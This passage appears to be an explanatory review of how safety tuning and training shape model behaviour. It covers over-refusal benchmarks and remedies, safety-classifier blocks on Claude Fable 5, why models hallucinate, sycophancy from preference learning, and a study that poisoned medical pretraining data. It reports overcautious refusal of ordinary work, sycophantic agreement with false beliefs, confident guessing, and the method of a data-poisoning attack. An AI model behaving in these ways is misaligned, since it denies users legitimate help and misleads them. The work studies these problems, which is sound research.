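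Lu and colleagues repeated the method on newer models, training them on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals written by GPT-4o. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B then resisted over 90% of harmful prompts, but they also refused 34% and 21% of the harmless XSTest prompts that resemble harmful ones. The smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B resisted only 72% of harmful prompts and still refused 27% of the harmless ones. Both rates rose as training went on, so stopping earlier would have reduced over-refusal but made the models less safe.

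Liu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on sets of 100,000 examples with different shares of safety data, then measured false refusals on XSTest. The false refusal rate rose from 63% with no safety data to 74% with 10% safety data, 84% with 40%, and 97% with only safety data. The upward trend is plausible, but the rates themselves are suspect because a model trained without safety examples should not refuse most harmless prompts. The paper's definition of the measure is also unclear.

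The choice of harmless examples can matter more than their number. Xue and colleagues tuned their altered Llama 3 on refusals combined with either about 22,000 general instructions or just 248 harmless examples built from the refusal triggers:

| | Before tuning | With general examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School mathematics refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
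| Database queries refused | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 17% | 100% | 59% |
| Harmful prompts that succeeded (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The paper's text says over-refusal fell below its starting level with the matched examples, but its figures show that it remained above that level. The near-total refusal of school mathematics seems specific to this fine-tuning method. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead, the model refused no mathematics problems with either set of examples. It still refused 98% of the hard OR-Bench prompts with the general examples, compared with 57% with the matched ones. It also let more harmful requests through with the matched examples, 25% compared with 8%.

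These proportions don't carry over directly to large models, where over-refusal can also appear after supervised training, as it did in Apertus 1.5. A developer has to check both rates after every stage.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

XSTest, from 2023, contains 250 harmless prompts that experts wrote and checked by hand. These prompts use alarming words in innocent ways, as in "How can I smash my exam next week?" The set also includes harmful prompts.

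OR-Bench, from 2024, uses a language model to write harmless prompts from toxic starting material and several other models to check them. It contains about 80,000 prompts in ten categories, including a hard subset of 1,319 that strong models still tend to refuse. The Apertus team pointed out that some of those 1,319 do deserve a refusal.

The same model can have very different refusal rates on the two tests. In the rerun by Lu and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B with standard safety tuning refused 34% of XSTest prompts and 66% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, but only 13% of those in OKTest, a similar set of 300 prompts. All three sets consist of prompts chosen to cause mistakes, so these rates don't estimate how often users would encounter refusals in ordinary use.

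XSTest is also small. If a model refuses 10% of its 250 prompts, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so the test can't reliably tell two good models apart. The prompts are also public, so developers can train on them. Lu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both trained on XSTest prompts, so their improvements on it are less informative than their improvements on other tests.

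Differences in scoring also contribute to the differences between studies. Lu et al. and Xue et al. counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which misses replies that politely avoid the question. Kim and Kim used a judge model that also counted partial refusals and overly cautious answers as failures. Its ratings agreed well with those of human reviewers.

The biggest omission from both tests is ordinary work, such as a nurse working through a long case history or a programmer whose agent stops halfway through a task. The tests mostly consist of short, isolated questions with alarming wording, and researchers usually run them without a product's safeguard classifiers.

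### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to add to the training data borderline prompts paired with helpful answers. When Lu and colleagues did this with XSTest prompts, Qwen2.5 7B answered 53% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, up from 34%, with no loss of safety. But Llama 3 8B did not improve on OR-Bench, and the smallest Qwen model got slightly worse.

Chen and colleagues had better results on some models by training on only 500 examples, of which 100 were borderline prompts with helpful answers. Llama 2 7B's chat model went from answering 26% of hard OR-Bench prompts to 66%. Its score on one safety test stayed at 96%, while its score on a second fell from 99.8% to 97.9%. Gemma 7B, a Google model, answered slightly fewer OR-Bench prompts than before. Some of the borderline training examples came from OR-Bench, although not from the part used for testing.

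Contrastive training tackles the similarity between harmful prompts and lookalikes more directly. Before teaching any refusals, Lu and colleagues trained the models to represent the two groups differently at a middle layer. They then applied the same safety tuning as before:

| | Safety tuning alone | With borderline answers added | With contrastive training first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B: hard OR-Bench prompts answered | 34% | 53% | 71% |
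| Qwen2.5 7B: harmful prompts resisted | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B: hard OR-Bench prompts answered | 59% | 59% | 85% |
| Llama 3 8B: harmful prompts resisted | 93% | 91% | 91% |
| Llama 3 8B: science questions right (OpenBookQA) | 45% | 45% | 39% |

The last row shows a drop in factual reliability. Lu and colleagues expected some loss because nothing in the contrastive stage explicitly protects the model's existing knowledge. Qwen2.5 7B lost three points on the same test but gained on two others, so the effect varies by model.

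Contrastive training did less well when Chen and colleagues compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 500 examples. On Llama 2 13B, it raised the share of hard OR-Bench prompts answered from 59% to only 62% and lowered the share of XSTest prompts answered from 90% to 84%. Their own method, which combines a contrastive objective with a change to how borderline examples update the weights, reached 73% on OR-Bench and 93% on XSTest. However, each team found its own method best, and Chen and colleagues used models that were already two or three years old.

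A third remedy is to write better refusals. Kim and Kim took 256 refusals from the dataset of Bianchi and colleagues and separated the stock line ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") from the explanation of what is wrong with the request. They then trained base models on different versions, keeping the prompts the same. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Refusals in the training data | XSTest lookalikes answered | OKTest lookalikes answered | Harmful requests answered, on two tests |
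|---|---|---|---|
| Stock line, then explanation | 39% | 41% | 2% and 2% |
| Stock line only | 48% | 44% | 3% and 2% |
| Explanation, then stock line | 60% | 54% | 2% and 4% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 60% | 2% and 6% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 80% | 72% | 4% and 5% |

A model can learn to begin with "I'm sorry" from surface cues alone, because the line is the same for every harmful request, but to explain that counterfeiting money is illegal, it has to consider what the user asked for. Removing the stock line did not make the model noticeably easier to jailbreak. It did answer slightly more harmful requests, and the training set had only 1,280 examples, so the method still needs to be tested at a realistic scale. OpenAI's safe completions also favour explanations over bare refusals.

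### Why most refusals can fall on harmless requests

Over-refusal matters more than its rate suggests because most requests are harmless. In an invented example, a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. It refuses 99% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones:

| | Requests | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 990 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 19,980 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 20,970 |

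About 95% of the refusals fall on harmless requests, although the system is right about 98% of the time. In general, if *b* is the share of requests that are harmful, *t* the refusal rate and *f* the over-refusal rate, the share of refusals that fall on harmless requests is

(1 − *b*)*f* / ((1 − *b*)*f* + *bt*)

Even if the service cut its over-refusal rate to 0.1%, half of its refusals would still be mistakes. If it instead made the system stricter, refusing 99.9% of harmful requests but also 2.1% of harmless ones, it would stop nine more harmful requests and refuse 999 more harmless ones. That would be a bad trade if the harmful requests were for rude jokes, but it could be a good one if answering any of the nine might help someone make a biological weapon.

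### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. It added classifiers to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work on building frontier AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports "very low rates of over-refusal" in the areas covered by its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity. The classifiers stopped many requests that the model itself would probably have answered.

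Anthropic's apps sent requests flagged by Fable 5's safeguards to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. The API blocked flagged requests by default, and developers had to set up any fallback themselves. At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. It had chosen to send most biology and chemistry requests to the older model so that it could release Fable 5 sooner.

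The share of requests blocked varied widely by subject, which an average over all sessions doesn't show. The unsigned *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The classifiers blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes. They blocked 11 of the 15 virology questions but none on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. With only 15 questions per subject, the exact percentages mean little, but the difference between biology and the unaffected subjects is clear.

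Professional evaluators had similar trouble. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. Vals AI scored the system twice on the science test GPQA Diamond. It got 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, enough to rank second, and 56% when blocked questions counted as failures, which would put it 94th.

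*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports the model's results on eight medical benchmarks, run through the API. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of questions on MedQA, which are in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 20.0% on PubMedQA, which are about research abstracts. GPT-5 and two older Claude models refused almost none. The MedQA refusals fell mostly on basic-science questions, and difficulty did not explain them. All three other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong.

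On RareBench, which asks for possible diagnoses from a list of symptoms, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. After the researchers removed the clinical role from the prompt, it still refused 90.7% of those. It almost always refused cases of severe inherited metabolic disease in children, such as phenylketonuria, but not cases of some adult autoimmune diseases. It answered two of three cases of Marfan syndrome, a genetic disorder of connective tissue, and refused the other.

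Okonkwo and colleagues' records suggest that classifiers were the main limit on the model's medical usefulness, although the researchers conclude that it was the model's willingness to engage. Every RareBench refusal was a block with no text, and some blocked answers on another benchmark already contained substantial clinical reasoning. The researchers were also surprised that the API never switched to Opus 4.8, but according to the system card, it doesn't do so by default.

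The safeguard against helping rival AI developers caused a separate dispute because users at first could not see when it was active. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised and made it visible. The company also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, as it confirmed on 7 August in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). To narrow the block, the company rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier should catch, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and asked internal and outside experts to comment. It then produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could get far more help with lab results, symptoms and coursework, and Anthropic announced no change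 to Fable 5's own weights.

The 85% reduction in fallbacks could come from better distinguishing harmless from dangerous requests, which can reduce both kinds of mistake, or from moving the classifier's boundary so that it catches less, which may let more dangerous requests through. Anthropic describes doing both. It says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but it does not report how many the classifier misses or how many of the remaining fallbacks are harmless. The outside measurements all predate the change.

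Cybersecurity users had to wait longer for a reduction in interventions. On 1 September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some of them could expect roughly 60% fewer per session. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

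Anthropic says classifiers still check every request to Fable 5 and its successors, Fable 5.1 and 5.2. After the August update, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development, and it now gives life scientists access to models with looser safeguards through a verification programme.

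## Why models state falsehoods, and how tuning changes that

A model can still give a false answer to a question that passes the classifiers and the refusal training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

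The paper, mostly by OpenAI researchers, traces such answers to two causes. Pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable in a base model, even if all its training data are true. Developers then tune and choose models by their scores on tests that reward guessing.

### Why a base model makes false statements

The proof compares writing with an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training distribution and half plausible falsehoods picked at random. A language model can sort the pile without further training. It calls a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

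err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is false, err_sort is the share of the pile it sorts wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output above the cut-off and the share of real text above it.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways of sorting wrongly:

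- **A falsehood above the cut-off.** It makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, at least twice as much.
- **A true statement below the cut-off.** Such statements are twice as common in real text as in the pile. A calibrated model writes about as much below the cut-off as real text contains, but true statements can fill at most |V|/|E| of that space. Falsehoods fill the rest.

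For each person there are 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If someone's birthday never appears in the training data, no method can sort the right date from the wrong ones better than chance, so err_sort is about one-half and the lower bound on false output approaches 100%. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so err_sort is small and base models rarely misspell words.

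Models can also make errors because they represent a problem badly. DeepSeek-V3 said there were two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because it reads tokens such as "EEP" instead of letters. DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if raising the probability of every statement above the cut-off by the same factor would improve the model's predictions, training tends to make that change. The bound therefore applies to base models but not necessarily to finished assistants. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would predict ordinary text very poorly.

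### Facts that appear only once

For facts with no pattern behind them, the theory gives a figure that researchers can estimate from the data. It builds on Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) and on a statistical method developed by Alan Turing. Turing's method uses the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate the probability that the next item will be new.

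Let *s* be the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples *N*. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ *s* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a calibrated base model should get roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. The corrections matter for small datasets. With a million examples the guaranteed minimum is only about 8%, and with 100 million it is about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can get close to the bound, so it isn't needlessly pessimistic within this simplified setting.

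This agrees with the evidence that models recall rare facts poorly, but the setting assumes that each fact has one fixed wording and that nothing else in the data helps predict it. Real facts are often partly predictable, as a surname can suggest a nationality.

### Tests and objections

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship using very simple models that predict each item from the one before. They trained each model on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year, then had it write 10,000 new ones. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose from about 0% to about 50%. The share of false records rose more slowly partly because miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts it.

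Researchers who fine-tuned language models on invented biographies also made models miscalibrated on purpose by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This moved probability towards well-learned facts and cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. The reduction was significant in six of eight configurations. The researchers think this challenges the practice of removing all duplicates from training data, but nobody has shown the same benefit in a large pretraining run. The paper's listed reviewers, A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, appear to be Kalai and Vempala themselves.

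The original theory assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that a model could never discover anything under this assumption. They add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data make plausible but don't settle. If half the statements on the frontier are true, a model exploring it would make, on average, one discovery for every hallucination. They trained two families of open-weight models to propose materials and DNA changes, and found that training sets with more one-off facts led to more correct proposals. Removing one-off facts to reduce hallucination could therefore make a model less useful for research.

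*Innovation* (2026) proves that any model that gives probability to unseen statements must hallucinate at a comparable rate, however much training data it has. The paper also shows that, under some of the older theory's assumptions, the 2023 bound becomes uninformative once the training data are large enough, so that bound alone does not rule out ending hallucination with more data.

Memory limits provide a separate explanation. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) treats a model as a compressed list of facts. If the list has too little space, the most efficient compression makes some falsehoods look exactly like facts. In experiments with small models trained from scratch, pushing a model to recognise more of the facts made it accept many more falsehoods.

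None of these theories explains errors about facts the model can recall correctly. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions that each describe one of two similar scientists and include a detail that rules out the other. For instance, a model asked to choose between Fermi and Einstein might pick Einstein for a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". Across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the models gave only a name. Many errors remained even when the model had correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. The researchers attribute the errors to strong associations from pretraining, such as the one between Einstein and relativity. Neither more facts nor a rule to abstain on unknown facts would fix these errors.

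### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine score this way. The exception, WildBench, has a model grade responses from 1 to 10, but under its instructions an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

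The remedy they propose is an old one from school examinations, a penalty for wrong answers. Choose a threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. A model that is right with probability *c* can expect

*c* − (1 − *c*) · *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*c* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *c* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only above the threshold.

| Threshold *t* | Points lost for a mistake | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
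|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives the correct figure.

The less familiar part of the proposal is to state the penalty for wrong answers in the question. A guess suits someone filling in a quiz but not someone checking a lift's weight limit, and the model cannot distinguish these cases if the penalty is hidden.

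To show how scoring affects a developer's choices, the *Nature* paper tests a simple safeguard on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The model answers twice, compares its two answers, and abstains if they disagree. The questions here do not mention any penalty:

| | Right, without and with the safeguard | Right minus wrong, without and with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 43, 52 |
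| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 5, 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 2, 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 7, 14 |

GPT-5 would have dropped on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy, even though its wrong answers fell from about 44% of the questions to 14%. This clearly demonstrates the incentive, but not how much of today's hallucination comes from it, because nobody has trained two otherwise identical leading models under the two scoring systems.

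### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Stating the penalty in the prompt helped somewhat in the *Nature* test. With a one-point penalty, GPT-5's net score rose from 5 to 18 even without the safeguard, and all four models abstained more as the threshold rose. But they still answered so often that, at penalties of 3 and 9, each would have scored better by abstaining on every question.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found even less response. They gave ten models difficult exam questions with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100, answering makes sense only above 99% confidence, but the models still answered almost everything. When the researchers, rather than the models, applied the penalty rule to the models' confidence ratings, GPT-5-mini's average score on the hardest test improved from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale where constant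 abstention scores zero. All ten models stayed below zero because their stated confidence was also too high.

A model that abstains often may simply be reacting to the prompt's wording. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models, taken from different stages of post-training. At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

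Much of this abstention was unnecessary. At a threshold of 0.5, the models with the added line answered only 7% of the questions. When Moon instead had a separate program decide whether to give each answer, based on the model's estimate of how likely it was to be true, the program let through 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. The program first needed questions with known answers to correct the estimates. When it learned the correction from well-known trivia and applied it to questions about more obscure subjects, it did worse at the 0.75 threshold than abstaining every time.

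A prompt's wording can also affect whether a model follows the rule. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B was given a prompt that worked for GPT-4o, but it abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and with 13 of them the model abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%.

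### Teaching new facts by fine-tuning

Adding missing facts to a model in post-training can make it less accurate on other questions. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues asked a Google model each question many times to find out which answers it already knew, then fine-tuned it on mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. As it finally memorised them, it began to give more wrong answers to other questions, including ones it could previously answer. Its accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned.

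Stopping early prevented most of this because the model had not yet memorised the new facts. Kalai and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, write that such fine-tuning can first lower the hallucination rate and later raise it. A common explanation is that a model trained to state things it has no basis for learns to do so in general. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

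Related work from the same year has similar findings. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal and colleagues) found that fine-tuning on obscure facts made models less accurate than fine-tuning on well-known ones, even though pretraining had covered both. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang and colleagues) found that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions come to resemble the answers given to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. If those answers are confident, the model guesses confidently, and if they are "I don't know", it tends to say that.

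Liu and colleagues, whose *PretrainRL* trains base models on rare facts, advise against adding much knowledge in post-training. They found tuned models harder to teach than base models and warn that intensive teaching at this stage can make a model forget other things. A developer who needs up-to-date facts may do better to put them in the prompt or let the model search, though the model still has an incentive to guess when a search finds nothing useful.

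### Training a model to abstain

Kang's result suggests testing a model on a set of questions, then building new training examples that express doubt on the ones it got wrong. Zhang and colleagues did roughly this in *R-Tuning* (2024), and their models became better at declining questions they could not answer, including in subjects outside the training data. The examples have to be matched to the model being trained, because a question that one model can't answer may be easy for another. Copying "I don't know" replies from a different model can therefore teach a model to decline questions it could answer.

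Liu and colleagues object that such training hides errors without correcting them, and that models can become "lazy" and abstain too much. But for a patient asking about a dose, a hidden error is much better than a stated one. It is harder to get the model to abstain on the right questions. For example, Apertus learned to abstain when asked about things that do not exist but still gave false answers to most short questions about real things.

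Developers can build the penalty into reinforcement learning. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a reward of 1 − *t* for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one and zero for "IDK". With *t* at 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85, which gives the same break-even point as the penalty above. The paper notes that the reward provides an incentive to abstain when unsure but does not ensure that the model can accurately estimate its own chance of being right.

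Moon's attempt shows that the result can be fragile. He fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to answer only above the stated threshold, using examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the easier threshold of 0.3, which was not in its training examples. At 0.75 it answered 1%. When he put "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question, the share it answered rose to at least 93%.

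Olmo did about as well when trained on another model's record of right and wrong answers as when trained on its own, so it had probably learned which questions are hard in general rather than which ones it could answer itself. With the same method, Qwen2.5 7B gained from training on its own record and did better than always abstaining at a threshold it had not seen, but Moon trained that model only once.

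Ordinary reinforcement learning can make models less willing to decline questions they can't answer. In mathematics and coding, the usual reward is one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, which encourages guessing. Song, Shi and Zhao measured the effect in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) by giving models mathematical problems with missing or contradictory information. After standard reinforcement learning, the models were over 80% less likely to decline these problems. Making unanswerable problems 10% of the training data restored much of the lost behaviour, with little loss on solvable problems, and also helped on some factual questions. The remedy is simple, but it was trained on problems whose content shows whether they are solvable. An obscure factual question can look just like an easy one, and the only difference is whether the model knows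 the answer.

### Warmth and sycophancy

Preference learning can also make a model less truthful, because it rewards the responses that raters like, and people often like to hear that they are right. Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, studied sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). In an existing set of human comparisons, they found that raters were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

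OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and bad ideas. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the reward that had limited sycophancy.

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on conversations in which a model had rewritten the replies to sound warmer while keeping their content. The warm versions had higher factual error rates than the originals, by up to 30 percentage points. They gave worse medical answers, were more willing to support conspiracy theories, and were more likely to accept a user's false belief, especially if the user said they were sad.

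Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, so a developer relying on them might have missed the problem. Models that the team trained in the same way to sound cold did not become less reliable, so fine-tuning alone is unlikely to have caused the errors. Someone who writes "I feel awful, and I'm sure the vaccine did this" wants comfort, and in human writing, comforting someone often involves agreeing with them. The training examples could bring out that association without containing any false statements.

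### Whether safety tuning costs accuracy

The best-known evidence that tuning can make a model's confidence less reliable is a pair of charts in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points, compared with 7.4 points after post-training. But tuning did not make the model less accurate in the report's other tests. It scored 73.7% on a set of exams before reinforcement learning from human feedback and 74.0% after, and post-training greatly improved its results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

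Moon found the same pattern in current open models. Between supervised fine-tuning and preference learning, the models' average overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy fell by only half a point. Dividing the model's raw scores by a single constant before converting them into probabilities removed nearly all the added overconfidence. A developer with access to those scores can make this correction, but it doesn't help a user who reads a confidently worded false answer.

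These results cover all of preference learning, not just its safety part. Other studies come closer to safety:

- Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained open models of up to about 7 billion parameters on people's preferences for helpful and harmless responses. Truthfulness fell by about a quarter on average. The models were small and old, and the preference data did not reward truth directly.
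- Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on refusals. With short refusals, it stopped answering nearly all harmful requests, but its average score on reasoning tests fell by about 31 percentage points. Safety examples with longer reasoning cost only about seven points, but the model still answered many more harmful requests.

Other experiments, however, found little or no loss. *Beyond SFT* found no drop in performance on difficult science questions after safety training by reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues found that including borderline questions with helpful answers in Llama 3 8B's safety tuning did not lower its science score, although contrastive training did.

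The training method therefore seems to matter more than the safety aim. Training a reasoning model on thousands of near-identical short refusals can teach it to stop reasoning, which hurts its mathematics regardless of what it learns to refuse. Training that keeps the reasoning and mixes in ordinary tasks lowers scores only slightly in the available tests. But these tests mostly measure reasoning and multiple-choice knowledge, so they could miss a fall in accuracy on obscure facts or a rise in confident errors in long answers. Developers of leading models have the checkpoints from before and after training on safety examples to measure this directly, but the published comparisons use smaller open models or combine safety training with the rest of tuning.

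### Current results

Models have improved quickly on Artificial Analysis's Omniscience test. Only three of the original 36 models got more questions right than wrong. In a later ranking by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra led with a net score of 44, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Fable 5.1 was also the most accurate, at 67%. Its wrong answers therefore came to about 24% of all questions, and the remaining 9% were abstentions or partly correct answers. The third-highest accuracy was 65%, which sets limits on Astra's figures:

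| | Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort | GPT-6 Astra, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% | 65% at most |
| Wrong answers | about 24% | about 21% at most |
| Abstentions and partly correct answers | about 9% | about 14% at least |
| Hallucination rate | about 73% | about 60% at most |
| Right minus wrong, per 100 questions | 43 | 44 |

Astra got fewer questions right than Fable 5.1 but made up for it by getting fewer wrong. With a penalty of 3 points per mistake, Fable 5.1 would have scored about −5 per 100 questions, so its higher accuracy would not help a user who needs to be 75% sure of an answer.

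On version 1.1 of the test, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, at 79%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, so whatever their accuracy, they answered at most about 4% of all questions incorrectly. A year of progress has produced both very knowledgeable models and very cautious ones. These results can't be compared directly with the 67% because the test version changed.

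The Claude results include answers from a weaker model whenever the safeguards intervened. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that Artificial Analysis counted such answers in Fable 5's scores on its main index, and it labels the later Claude entries the same way. The safeguards could therefore slightly lower the measured accuracy even if safety tuning did not affect the model's own knowledge.

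Small models can also have some of the lowest hallucination rates. MiniCPM5-1B, which has roughly a billion parameters, had the lowest rate in the earlier ranking, 1%. A model that small can't know the answers to many difficult questions, so it must have abstained on most of them.

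## How small amounts of false or narrow data change a model

A model often gets rare facts wrong because little of its training text covers them. For the same reason, a few false documents on a narrow subject can influence a model more than their share of the training data suggests. Such documents are also hard to find because developers train on far more text than anyone could read.

### False medical text in pretraining data

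Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University tested this in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US health agency, describes the study as a simulated data-poisoning attack, in which the researchers deliberately planted false text in The Pile, a public pretraining dataset. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, which appear in about 4.5% of The Pile's documents. They replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields with convincing falsehoods written by GPT-3.5. Models trained on the altered data gave more false answers about the targeted topics and more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

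The team then tested a smaller amount of false data. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes the finding that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this level, but that figure means little without the rate for an unaltered model. The 4.8% figure does include that comparison, and the increase is modest, so Tangermann's headline goes too far in calling the whole model compromised.

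Describing the amount of false data as a share of the whole dataset is also misleading. If 60 topics appear in 4.5% of the documents, an average topic appears in about 0.075%. Falsehoods about one such topic that make up 0.001% of all the text are then more than 1% of the text that mentions the topic, and probably a larger share of the text mainly about it.

The altered models scored about as well as normal ones on five medical benchmarks. A broad test can miss such a narrow change. For example, on a hypothetical exam with 1,000 questions, ten of them on vaccines, a model that got three more vaccine questions wrong would lose 0.3 percentage points, which could pass for ordinary variation between training runs. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* cites the study as evidence that benchmark scores alone can't be the main sign that a medical model is safe.

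Instruction tuning and changes to the prompt did not repair the models. The team had more success with a program that checks the models' medical statements against a database of established relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. NYU Langone, New York University's hospital system, reports that the program caught 91.9% of the harmful content but does not give its false-alarm rate.

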